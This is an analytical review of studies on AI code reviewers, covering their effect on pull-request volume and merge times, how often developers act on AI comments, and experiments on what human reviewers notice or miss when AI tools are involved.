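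One of the paper's robustness checks also contains an error. It replaces the yes-or-no measure of adoption with the share of a maintainer's requests that Copilot reviewed each month. The table marks the result for human requests with three stars, meaning that a result this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the coefficient is 0.216 and its standard error is 0.234, a result that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.36), so either the stars or one of the numbers must be wrong. For bot requests, the coefficient of 0.233 and standard error of 0.102 give a p-value of about 0.02, which corresponds to two stars rather than three. The check therefore supports the rise in bot requests, but the printed numbers don't support the rise in human requests.

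### How much faster requests merged

To study speed, Xu and colleagues used a different model on 643,272 pull requests, of which 500,419 merged. The model estimates a hazard, the rate at which open requests get merged, and a hazard ratio compares two such rates. The ratio was 1.042 for human requests with a Copilot review and 0.785 for bot requests with a Copilot review. If 10% of the open requests without a Copilot review merged on a given day, about 10.4% of the human requests with one would merge, and about 7.9% of the bot requests with one.

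A ratio of 1.042 means that requests merged about 4% sooner if the merging rate stays constant, but not necessarily otherwise. At a constant rate, a median wait of 24 hours would fall to 23 for human requests and rise to almost 31 for bot requests.

This model compares requests that Copilot reviewed with unreviewed requests in the same project, not adopters with non-adopters. Both ratios are hard to interpret because the unreviewed group mixes requests from people and bots, and bots' requests tended to merge slowly long before AI reviewers existed. If Copilot had no effect, bot requests merged at 75% of the human rate, and bots opened 16% of the unreviewed requests, the unreviewed group as a whole would merge at about 96% of the human rate. Compared with that group, human requests would have a ratio of about 1.04 and bot requests about 0.78, which are almost exactly the published results.

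The 16% is an assumption, so this doesn't show that Copilot had no effect. A better analysis would compare pull requests that Copilot reviewed with those it didn't, separately for requests opened by bots and by people.

The estimate also depends on whether the size of the change is taken into account. When the researchers did this and combined human and bot requests, the hazard ratio for a Copilot review rose to 1.157 for changes of average size. Copilot had presumably been reviewing larger changes, which take longer to merge. The ratio fell by about 2% each time the number of added lines doubled, so the advantage would disappear only for requests more than a hundred times the average size. Adjusting for other factors, such as urgency or difficulty, might also change the result, but the researchers could not do so.

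A 4% difference is too small and uncertain to refute the prediction that AI reviewers won't shorten time to merge. The 16% figure is stronger evidence against the prediction, but without a fairer comparison group it doesn't clearly show that time to merge fell.

### Slower closing at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) found a slowdown after the software division of Beko, a home appliance manufacturer, introduced an AI reviewer in November 2023. The tool used a GPT-4 model, far weaker than current ones, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The study covered 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 opened after the tool was introduced.

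| Project | Average time to close, before → after | Human comments per request, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2h 48m → 4h 38m | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6h 06m → 3h 07m | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| AI solutions hub | 20h 22m → 30h 51m | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5h 52m → 8h 20m | 0.31 → 0.28 |

Average closing time rose by 42% overall but fell by almost half in one project. Human comments dropped slightly overall, though not by a statistically significant amount; they doubled in one project and fell steeply in another. In those two projects, closing time and human comments moved in the same direction. The AI reviewer may have affected the two teams in opposite ways, or the kind of work may have changed, since difficult changes take longer and attract more discussion.

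Cihan and colleagues suggest that developers needed time to deal with the additional comments. The AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 per pull request, over ten times as many as people did. Pull-request authors had to label some of these comments, and they marked about three-quarters of that group as resolved. The labeling may have caused some of the delay, because in May 2024 Beko began requiring authors to record what they had done about each comment before they could close a request. The researchers also warn that their data are concentrated in the summer, when many developers were on vacation. They had no comparison group, so they could not separate the effects of labeling and vacations from the effect of the tool.

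*The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (Collante, Abedu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It examined 25,473 GitHub pull requests for signs that somebody had used GPT to help with the review. Requests with such signs took a median of 9 hours to resolve, compared with 23 hours for the others. But people chose when to ask GPT for help and when to mention it. They may have done so mostly on requests that already had an active reviewer, which would have moved quickly anyway. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) also associates reviews initiated by an AI agent with shorter delays, but projects may direct their simpler changes to agents.

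### More code for the same reviewers

AI reviewers spread at the same time as tools that write code. If a project receives more pull requests but has the same number of human reviewers, each request will probably wait longer, whether or not an AI has commented on it. A project may also adopt an AI reviewer because its human reviewers were already falling behind.

According to Quartz (2026), a study by MIT and Wharton researchers found that autocomplete tools increased the amount of code developers submitted for review by about 40%, and that conversational assistants brought the increase to 140%.

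Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how review changes when companies adopt coding agents, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design that treats each firm as the adopter. They argue that the timing of adoption is partly arbitrary, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth.

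The study's August version, with data to March 2026, estimated that agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that a November revision, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026, finds larger effects. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%. Completed tasks rose by only 13.7%, a borderline statistically significant estimate.

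Volume probably explains only part of this. A longer queue explains why a request waits for a reviewer, but the review itself also took 58.5% longer. Busy reviewers might have been switching between more requests. The code may also have been worse, since Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Company rules could also add to the delay. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a firm that began requiring a senior developer's approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages.

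These effects are large enough to explain Xu and colleagues' main results. Suppose a third of the Copilot adopters began receiving agent-written code at the same time, beyond any such change in the comparison group, and that it had the same effects as at Chen and Stratton's firms. Even if the AI reviewer did nothing, requests would rise by about 12% and comments per request by about 13%, close to the 10% and 14% that Xu and colleagues found. Open-source projects differ from companies and the one-third is a guess, but the overlap between the two kinds of adoption wouldn't need to be unusually large to produce these results.

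Conversely, Chen and Stratton's estimates for coding agents may include some effect of AI reviewers. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms in the revised version's data, which end in August 2026, had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. To separate the effects of agents and reviewers, a company could turn its AI reviewer on for a random half of its pull requests, so that both halves came from the same authors and waited for the same human reviewers.

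### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

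| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Individual reviewers commented about as often after their projects adopted AI reviewers as before. The share of requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many requests, so the number with a comment grew by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the additional requests without comment, rather than leaving the discussion to the AI.

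The AI reviewer may still have made those silent approvals easier to give. He and colleagues couldn't test this, because the whole company got AI review at about the same time, which left no comparison group. They could estimate the effect of writing code with AI, because developers started in different months. The average review time for a developer's requests rose by about 12% after that developer started writing code with AI.

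They also compared pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written with other requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9% more human comments. The AI-written requests did not go through more rounds of revision, so repeated corrections don't seem to explain the delay. This fits the prediction that machine-written requests will wait longer even when an AI has reviewed them. The true gap may be larger, because the company later began approving some requests automatically.

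The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, and authors were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. These measures showed no sudden drop in quality, but they would miss problems that take months to surface.

In open-source projects, agent-written pull requests sometimes merge faster than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined public projects that already received work from coding agents. In every month it covered, the median agent-written request merged faster than the median human one. Agent-written requests were also more likely to merge without review, which may explain part of the difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from OpenAI's Codex merged faster than people's, while requests from Copilot's coding agent merged more slowly.

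The same study found significantly more comments on pull requests from three agents (Copilot, Cursor and Devin) than on people's. A project that starts receiving these agents' work could therefore see more comments per request without adopting an AI reviewer. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human comments per thousand lines of code have been falling in open-source AI projects, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI writing by the end of the period studied. The rate also fell on requests with no such traces, until it was about as low as on AI-written ones. A before-and-after study in those projects could easily mistake this decline for an effect of an AI reviewer.

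## How often AI review comments lead to code changes

Researchers measure how often developers follow an AI reviewer's advice by tracing individual comments and checking what happened to the code afterwards, because counts of pull requests and comments don't measure this. Their estimates range from under 1% to almost 74%, mostly because the studies counted different things. In studies that counted a comment as followed only if the code changed, open-source developers followed at most about a quarter of AI comments, compared with roughly 50% to 60% of human ones.

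### Suggestions that developers adopted

On GitHub, a reviewer can put replacement code in a special block that the author can apply directly. Zhong and colleagues found 88,011 such suggestions from AI reviewers and 25,673 from people. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones.

A suggestion counted as adopted only if a later commit changed the exact line it was attached to, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original code, and the change remained in the merged code.

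This definition misses some of the comments' influence. If an AI reviewer suggests a check inside a function and the developer adds it where the function is called instead, the suggestion counts as unadopted. The researchers sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that somebody had replied to. In 24% of cases the developer had fixed the problem differently, and in another 11% the developer claimed to have fixed it but the researchers found no matching commit. The suggestion was wrong in 29% of cases.

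At these rates, developers adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones. AI reviewers therefore contributed about as many changes as people did, but developers had to deal with 3.4 times as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people.

The gap in adoption rates between human and AI comments depends on more than how often each is right. An author may have to accept a maintainer's suggestion to get a pull request merged, but can usually ignore an AI reviewer's. Human reviewers also have limited time, so they probably leave out many minor remarks that an AI reviewer would post.

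Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment. On human-written code, 24.5% of AI-started conversations led to a related code change without any reply, and roughly 60% ended with neither a reply nor a change. When a person replied, a change followed directly in 19.1% of cases and after another exchange in 7.2%. People seem to reply mainly when they disagree. The comparable figure for conversations that people started on human-written code was 47.6%, even though almost a third of their opening comments were questions, which may not have called for a change.

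The results also count against a prediction drawn from coverage bots, that developers would act on reports of specific defects more often than on advice about structure. Developers adopted 16.7% of AI suggestions about defects and 16.8% of those about improving the code. All of these suggestions came with replacement code, so they were about equally easy to apply. How easy a suggestion is to apply may matter more than its subject.

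### Comments from four early tools

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied AI reviewers that projects run through GitHub Actions. They collected 22,326 comments from 178 repositories but could assess only 4,486 of them, from four tools. They kept only English comments on merged pull requests, which removed most of the most popular tool's comments because many were in Korean. For comparison, they took 1,166 human comments from the same repositories and period.

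One language model classified each comment by whether it contained a specific suggestion rather than a summary or vague advice such as "test thoroughly". A second model compared the reviewed code with the merged version to check whether developers had fully followed at least one suggestion. On 150 comments that people had also labeled, this method identified the addressed ones with about 92% accuracy. Most of the comments were easier to judge because nobody changed the file again after the review.

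| Source | Comments | With a specific suggestion | Addressed, of all comments | Addressed, of specific suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 77% | 19.2% | 26% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 94% | 6.5% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 60% | 4.2% | 7% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 80% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 80% | 60.0% | 79% |

The paper's tables show that the rates of 0.9% to 19.2% are shares of all comments, although they are described in the discussion as shares of "valid" comments. Excluding vague comments raises the AI rates a little and the human rate a lot.

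This study covered only merged pull requests, so the gap can't come from AI reviewers commenting on more requests that were never merged. Differences in authors' experience don't explain it either. Human reviewers wrote mostly to people fairly new to the project, who might take more advice, but authors at every level of experience addressed at least 60% of specific human suggestions and at most about 16% of specific AI ones.

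The most successful tool attached its comments to particular blocks of changed lines and gave its model over 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities. ChatGPT-CodeReview gave its model a short, generic request and posted one comment per file. The choice of model also mattered, since ChatGPT-CodeReview's addressed rate was 5.5% with GPT-3.5 models and 16.4% with GPT-4 models. But developers ignored nearly everything code-review-gpt posted, even though it also used GPT-4 models.

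Sun and colleagues also looked for features of a comment or its context that predict a change:

- Developers addressed 23% of the AI suggestions that consisted mostly of code, compared with 4% of those that contained none.
- Authors with up to 124 earlier commits in the project addressed 16%, and those with more than about 1,000 addressed 3%.
- When a developer had asked ChatGPT-CodeReview for the review, the rate was 13%, compared with 7% for automatic reviews. Only 86 suggestions came from requested reviews, and someone who asks for advice is more likely to want it.

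Some of these patterns may come from differences between tools or projects. For example, if the best tool also included the most code in its comments, code would look more persuasive than it is. To separate such influences, the researchers trained a statistical model on 33 features, and it classified 91.7% of the AI suggestions correctly. However, developers addressed only 9.2% of the suggestions, so a model that always predicted "not addressed" would have been right 90.8% of the time.

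Sun and colleagues found that the more text people and tools had already posted on a pull request, the more likely developers were to address the next AI comment. This is indirect evidence against another prediction, that developers would ignore a larger share of automated comments as these multiplied. However, a long discussion may simply mean that the author was still revising the code.

### Why Beko's figure is so much higher

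At Beko, pull request authors had to label each AI comment "resolved", "won't fix" or "closed" before closing the pull request. They marked 73.8% of the comments as resolved, though Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have chosen "resolved" when another label was accurate.

Some pull-request authors probably marked comments as resolved without changing anything. Authors marked about 1,039 comments as resolved, but the researchers counted only 157 commits after review comments, including those that followed a human comment. One commit can address several comments, but each would have had to address more than six on average, and the tool left an average of only 3.65 comments on each pull request. The gap could also arise if the commit count covers fewer pull requests than the count of resolved comments.

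The labels are also a poor guide to whether developers liked the comments. Developers on the project that resolved the largest share of comments (90%) rated the reviews 3.0 out of 5 on average, while those on the project that resolved the smallest share (55%) rated them 4.0. There were only 38 ratings, so this reversal could be due to chance.

Excluding comments from the denominator also raises the figure. Cihan and colleagues extracted 4,408 comments but analyzed only 1,408. They dropped comments from before the labeling policy and those that pull-request authors had left active or pending. If none of the dropped comments had led to a change, the rate would be 24%. The true rate is probably higher than that, since developers had no reason to label the earlier comments even when they followed them.

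Beko also differs from open-source projects in ways that could raise the true rate: it chose and customized its tool, and its developers were employees whose manager wanted them to use it. But a study of open-source projects shows that the way resolution is measured can produce a figure like Beko's without these conditions. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 AI comments from 341 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved on GitHub. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

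This measure also errs in the other direction. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the advice but left the thread open. Their results do agree with those of Sun and colleagues on replacement code. Developers resolved or acknowledged 75.5% of the comments that included it and 64.6% of the others. They also resolved or acknowledged comments about maintainability slightly more often than those about defects, which is further evidence against the prediction that defect reports would do better.

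The choice of denominator changes the acceptance rate even more in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found 332,693 CodeRabbit comments in 239 projects and analyzed the 31,073 that had a developer's reply. Developers accepted the advice in 36.4% of these replies, discussed it with another person in 7.3%, and rejected it in 56.3%. The accepted comments are 3.4% of all the CodeRabbit comments, but this greatly underestimates the share that developers followed, because they often apply a fix without replying.

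The rejection rate is probably too high. Lin and colleagues used a language model to sort the replies, and told it to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the advice or tagged another person. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit for an explanation would count as rejecting the comment. CodeRabbit also learns from developers' replies, so developers have more reason to explain why they reject a comment than to say they agree with one.

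| Study | Which AI comments | What counted as success | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | Labeled, on merged requests | Author's label | 73.8% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot's, in Python projects | Thread marked resolved | 72.9% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit's, with a reply | Reply accepts the advice | 36.4% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | First comments on human-written code | Related change merged, without a reply | 24.5% | 47.6% |
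| Sun and colleagues | English, on merged requests | Later change follows a suggestion | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Those with replacement code | Similar code merged | 16.6% | 56.5% |

The three lowest AI figures are the most informative about open-source projects, because they are based on what happened to the code. But they are out of date, because all the comments in the table are from before mid-2026, when models became much better at finding bugs. Lin and colleagues estimate that CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose by half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

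Even a related change may not solve the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a program accepts an order for −3 items, although it should reject every quantity below one. The developer blocks negative numbers but forgets zero. A later commit blocks zero, but a commit after that accidentally allows it again. Researchers who stopped checking after the first fix would count the comment as addressed, although the final code still accepts orders for zero items.

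### Is an ignored comment a wasted one?

Some comments are useful even if the pull request doesn't change. Lin and colleagues counted a suggestion as accepted if the developer opened a ticket to deal with it later. A search for code changes in the same pull request would miss these cases. They also found comments that led a reviewer to ask a colleague who knew the system better, and both people may have learned something whatever they decided.

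Other comments waste time. In Lin and colleagues' data, 43% of the rejected comments reported a problem that did not exist. Another 24% pointed out shortcuts that the developer had taken on purpose, such as leaving out error handling in a prototype, so they could be technically correct without telling the developer anything new.

We know least about the largest group, the comments that developers neither answered nor acted on. A developer may have read a comment and disagreed, or never have opened it. Given how many real bugs AI reviewers can now find, some of these comments are probably correct. Researchers could ask maintainers to judge a random sample, to learn whether most are wrong and developers are right to ignore them, or whether many are right and projects are merging bugs that a tool had already pointed out.

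A low adoption rate matters less when the adopted suggestions are valuable. If developers adopt one suggestion in six and spend a minute dismissing each of the others, they spend five minutes on dismissals for every adopted change. That is little time to spend if the change prevents an outage, but a lot if it renames a variable.

Adopted suggestions don't always improve the code. Zhong and colleagues compared source files before and after each adopted suggestion. AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code and human ones 0.09. AI suggestions also made the code slightly more complex, while human ones made it slightly simpler. These differences are tiny, and extra lines may be justified if they handle an error the author forgot. But a high adoption rate could hide a gradual increase in unnecessary code.

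### Pull requests that only bots reviewed

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared how often pull requests were merged after comments from automated reviewers, people or both. They used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests written by coding agents, and focused on those whose reviews neither approved the change nor formally requested revisions. Maintainers merged 127 of the 281 pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers (45.2%), and 804 of the 1,176 with comments only from people (68.4%). The merge rate for pull requests with both kinds of comment was in between.

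The researchers attribute much of this difference to noise. They scored the automated comments on the 98 bot-only pull requests that were closed without merging. On 60% of those pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained a useful signal.

The score depends on keywords for problems such as crashes, security holes and poor performance. The researchers checked the matches by hand, but a comment that points out a wrong comparison sign might contain none of the keywords and count as noise. More importantly, they did not score the 127 bot-only requests that merged. If those had just as many noisy comments, noise can't explain why the others failed. The comments on 36 of the 98 closed requests came from GitHub's security scanning account, so the results don't describe AI reviewers alone.

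Neglect could produce the same difference, whatever the quality of the automated comments. If maintainers don't want a change or never look at it, nobody writes a human comment and the request ends up in the bot-only group. Consistent with this, Chowdhury and colleagues found that 19.9% of bot-only requests were still open, compared with 10.0% of those with only human comments. Among requests that had been merged or closed, the merge rate was 56% for the bot-only group and 76% for the human-only group, so most of the gap remains. But projects also close neglected requests, sometimes with a bot, so neglect could explain some of that gap too.

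Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, used a larger part of the same dataset, limited to pull requests that were no longer open. Their totals imply that maintainers merged 48% of the 1,249 requests without human comments and 63% of the 9,799 with them. The gap also appears in this larger sample, though the two studies overlap.

Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected pull requests from the group with human comments. Only 36% had clearly failed because of the agent's work. Another 31% failed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. If the bot-only requests failed for similar reasons, better automated comments would have led to few of them being accepted.

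### Who reviews AI-written pull requests

Most AI-written pull requests get no review comments from people. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 of them in popular projects, also from AIDev, and found that 61% had no review comments. Of the 12,975 with comments, 58.8% had comments only from AI, 10.1% only from people, and 31.1% from both. The paper's text gives 40.34% for the last group, but this must be a misprint, since the count is 4,034 and the paper's table gives the correct percentage.

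A comparison within the same projects doesn't support the idea that people avoid AI-written code, although these figures suggest it. The percentages below are shares of all pull requests, calculated from Duma and colleagues' counts.

| In projects with both kinds of author | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review comments | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Comments only from AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
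| Comments from people and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Comments only from people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human comment | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments per request, excluding commands to tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People commented on almost the same share of each kind of pull request. So the high share of unreviewed requests in the full sample seems to come mostly from projects where people comment on few pull requests of any kind.

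On AI-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. When these instructions and the commands to other automation are excluded, AI-written requests received about 40% fewer human comments each. Some of the instructions may have contained real criticism, because a reviewer who tells an agent to fix a missing check has found a problem in the code. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

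*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found far more human review in open-source AI projects than Duma and colleagues did in the projects they studied. In a typical month, 80% of pull requests not written by AI received a formal human review, and the share for AI-written ones was only about 8 percentage points lower. Besides covering different projects, *Comprehension Audits* counted approvals without a comment as reviews, while Duma and colleagues did not. People still approved most pull requests, but by June 2026 their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level on AI-written requests and to 46% on the others.

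## Experiments on what human reviewers notice and miss

If a maintainer approves a change without comment, the project's history doesn't show whether she read every line or only those an AI reviewer had marked. Experiments can get closer to an answer because researchers can plant defects, decide who sees which comments, and count how many defects each person finds. Most experiments so far are small and use short programs that the participants had never seen.

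### What an earlier comment or the order of files does

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a comment from an earlier reviewer makes people look for the same kind of bug and overlook others. Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment that correctly pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

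| Bug left to find | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1: same type (missing value not handled) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1: different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2: same type (unusual case not handled) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2: different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Java developers rarely check whether a function might receive a missing value, because they expect the calling code to prevent this. The comment reminded them to check. Developers already look for unusual cases, so a reminder about those helped less, if at all.

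Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments don't distract reviewers from other types of bug, but the evidence is weak. In the two changes combined, 63% of reviewers who saw a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those who did not. With so few participants, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 29 percentage points to a gain of 11. The comment in the study was correct and appeared to come from a person, whereas an AI reviewer may post several comments, some of them wrong.

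Reviewers pay uneven attention to files even when nobody has commented. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files shown earlier received more comments. They then ran an experiment, swapping the positions of two files with defects. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

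*Does Order Matter?* (2026) cautions that a file can attract more comments without being reviewed more effectively. But its experiment measured defects found, and the results suggest that it is fairer to compare AI-assisted review with ordinary review than with an even reading of every file. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a reviewer who concentrates on the lines an AI has marked may be replacing one uneven way of reading with another.

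### Reviews that started from an AI's comments

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how AI comments affect human reviewers. Yang and colleagues still cited it in October 2026 as the controlled evidence on the subject, although it used GPT-4, by then an older model.

Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues in six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional defects. Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience completed 72 reviews. They did a third of the reviews without help and another third starting from GPT-4's review, which they could edit, delete or add to. For the last third, they started from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves but told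 participants that it came from an AI.

| Average per review, unless noted | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

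Giving people GPT-4's reviews made their final reviews longer but didn't help them find more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the other issues GPT-4 raised as mostly minor. Those issues averaged 1.6 on a severity scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones.

GPT-4 pointed out 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers had kept those comments and searched as well as unaided reviewers did, they would have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of roughly 71%. They reached only 50%, which suggests that they searched less once they had a list. But the shortfall may also have arisen because GPT-4 missed the same issues that people find difficult. The sample is also small, and the researchers' statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's review halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue.

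The complete review, which listed every planted problem, doesn't seem to have made people search less. Reviewers who started from it reported an average of 5.6 issues beyond those supplied. Unaided reviewers reported about 5.7 issues beyond the planted ones (7.7 in total, about two of them planted).

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers' attention moved to the places the AI had marked. They infer this from the lines that reviewers commented on, because they did not track where people looked. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines in total, and those with GPT-4's reviews commented on 371. Part of this gap arises because everyone who reviewed the same program with GPT-4's help received the same comments and kept most of them, so their reviews would overlap even if each person had read the whole program. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in all three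 conditions. The results therefore only partly support the prediction that people check unmarked lines less carefully.

AI reviews did not save time, even when they were complete and correct. Reviewing took about 15 minutes longer, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements as errors. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a company experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average pull request review by 23%. The two results may be compatible, since a company's review times can include the wait before someone starts. Tufano and colleagues' participants also had to learn an unfamiliar program, and a list of its faults does little to speed that up. A maintainer who already knows the code might check the AI's comments much faster.

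The complete review was hypothetical in 2024, but it may now be a better guide to current tools than GPT-4's review. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best AI reviewer listed the known bug 72% of the time. But real AI reviews still contain false findings, unlike the complete review.

### When the AI recommends a decision

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond when an AI recommends accepting or rejecting a change. The researchers recruited 34 people online, about half of them working developers. Each person judged nine pull requests from a collection of simple Python algorithms, with advice from GPT-4o in three different forms.

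| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Trust (1–5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 66.7% | 3.41 | 164 s |
| Recommendation and comments | 89.2% | 3.77 | 148 s |
| The same, plus explanations attached to the code | 77.5% | 3.99 | 166 s |

The comments made people more likely to follow the recommendation. This was the only difference in agreement that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A programming error caused some pull requests to appear more often with one form of advice than another, so differences between the pull requests could explain part of the result.

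The researchers suggest that detailed explanations lowered agreement by giving people more to question, and they see such questioning as potentially healthy. But in this experiment the AI's recommendation always matched the project's real decision, so by the study's standard every disagreement was a mistake. One participant, reading carefully, wrongly accepted a change that the AI had advised rejecting because its arguments seemed to contradict its conclusion.

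The AI was never wrong, so the 89% could reflect either good judgment or blind acceptance. The participants also had no stake in the code, and nothing would have broken if they had accepted a bad change.

### Defects that passed the automated checks

People who oversee coding agents face a problem much like that of a maintainer whose AI reviewer has found nothing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

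One of these hidden defects was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed it. A participant could have found it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

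In 65 of the 71 attempts, reviewers did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those they only did something generic, such as rerunning an example or telling the agent to check its work. In 35 attempts they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant. Many of the failures therefore came from poorly chosen tests, which a rule requiring people to "review carefully" would not fix.

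Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. People who find a defect also need time to fix it, so this difference doesn't show that slower reading finds more defects. Self-rated programming skill was associated with success. The success rate was 57% for advanced programmers and 17% for beginners, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

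An obvious failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a task with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the result is tentative.

Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before starting the second round of three tasks, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. Such feedback might help reviewers at work too, but some of the improvement may be specific to the experiment. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". A third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, and someone who knows that has more reason to be suspicious than a maintainer reading routine changes. Another participant, however, checked less because the tasks felt unimportant, whereas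 a maintainer would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake.

### What eye tracking adds

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations looked as they each reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as written by a language model. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

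Participants looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer in more complex passages. They did not read it more thoroughly, judging by the length of the jumps their eyes made between points. The label may have attracted attention for reasons unrelated to AI, because it also highlighted the passage and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. If highlighting alone attracts attention, an AI reviewer's comment probably does too, whether or not the comment is correct.

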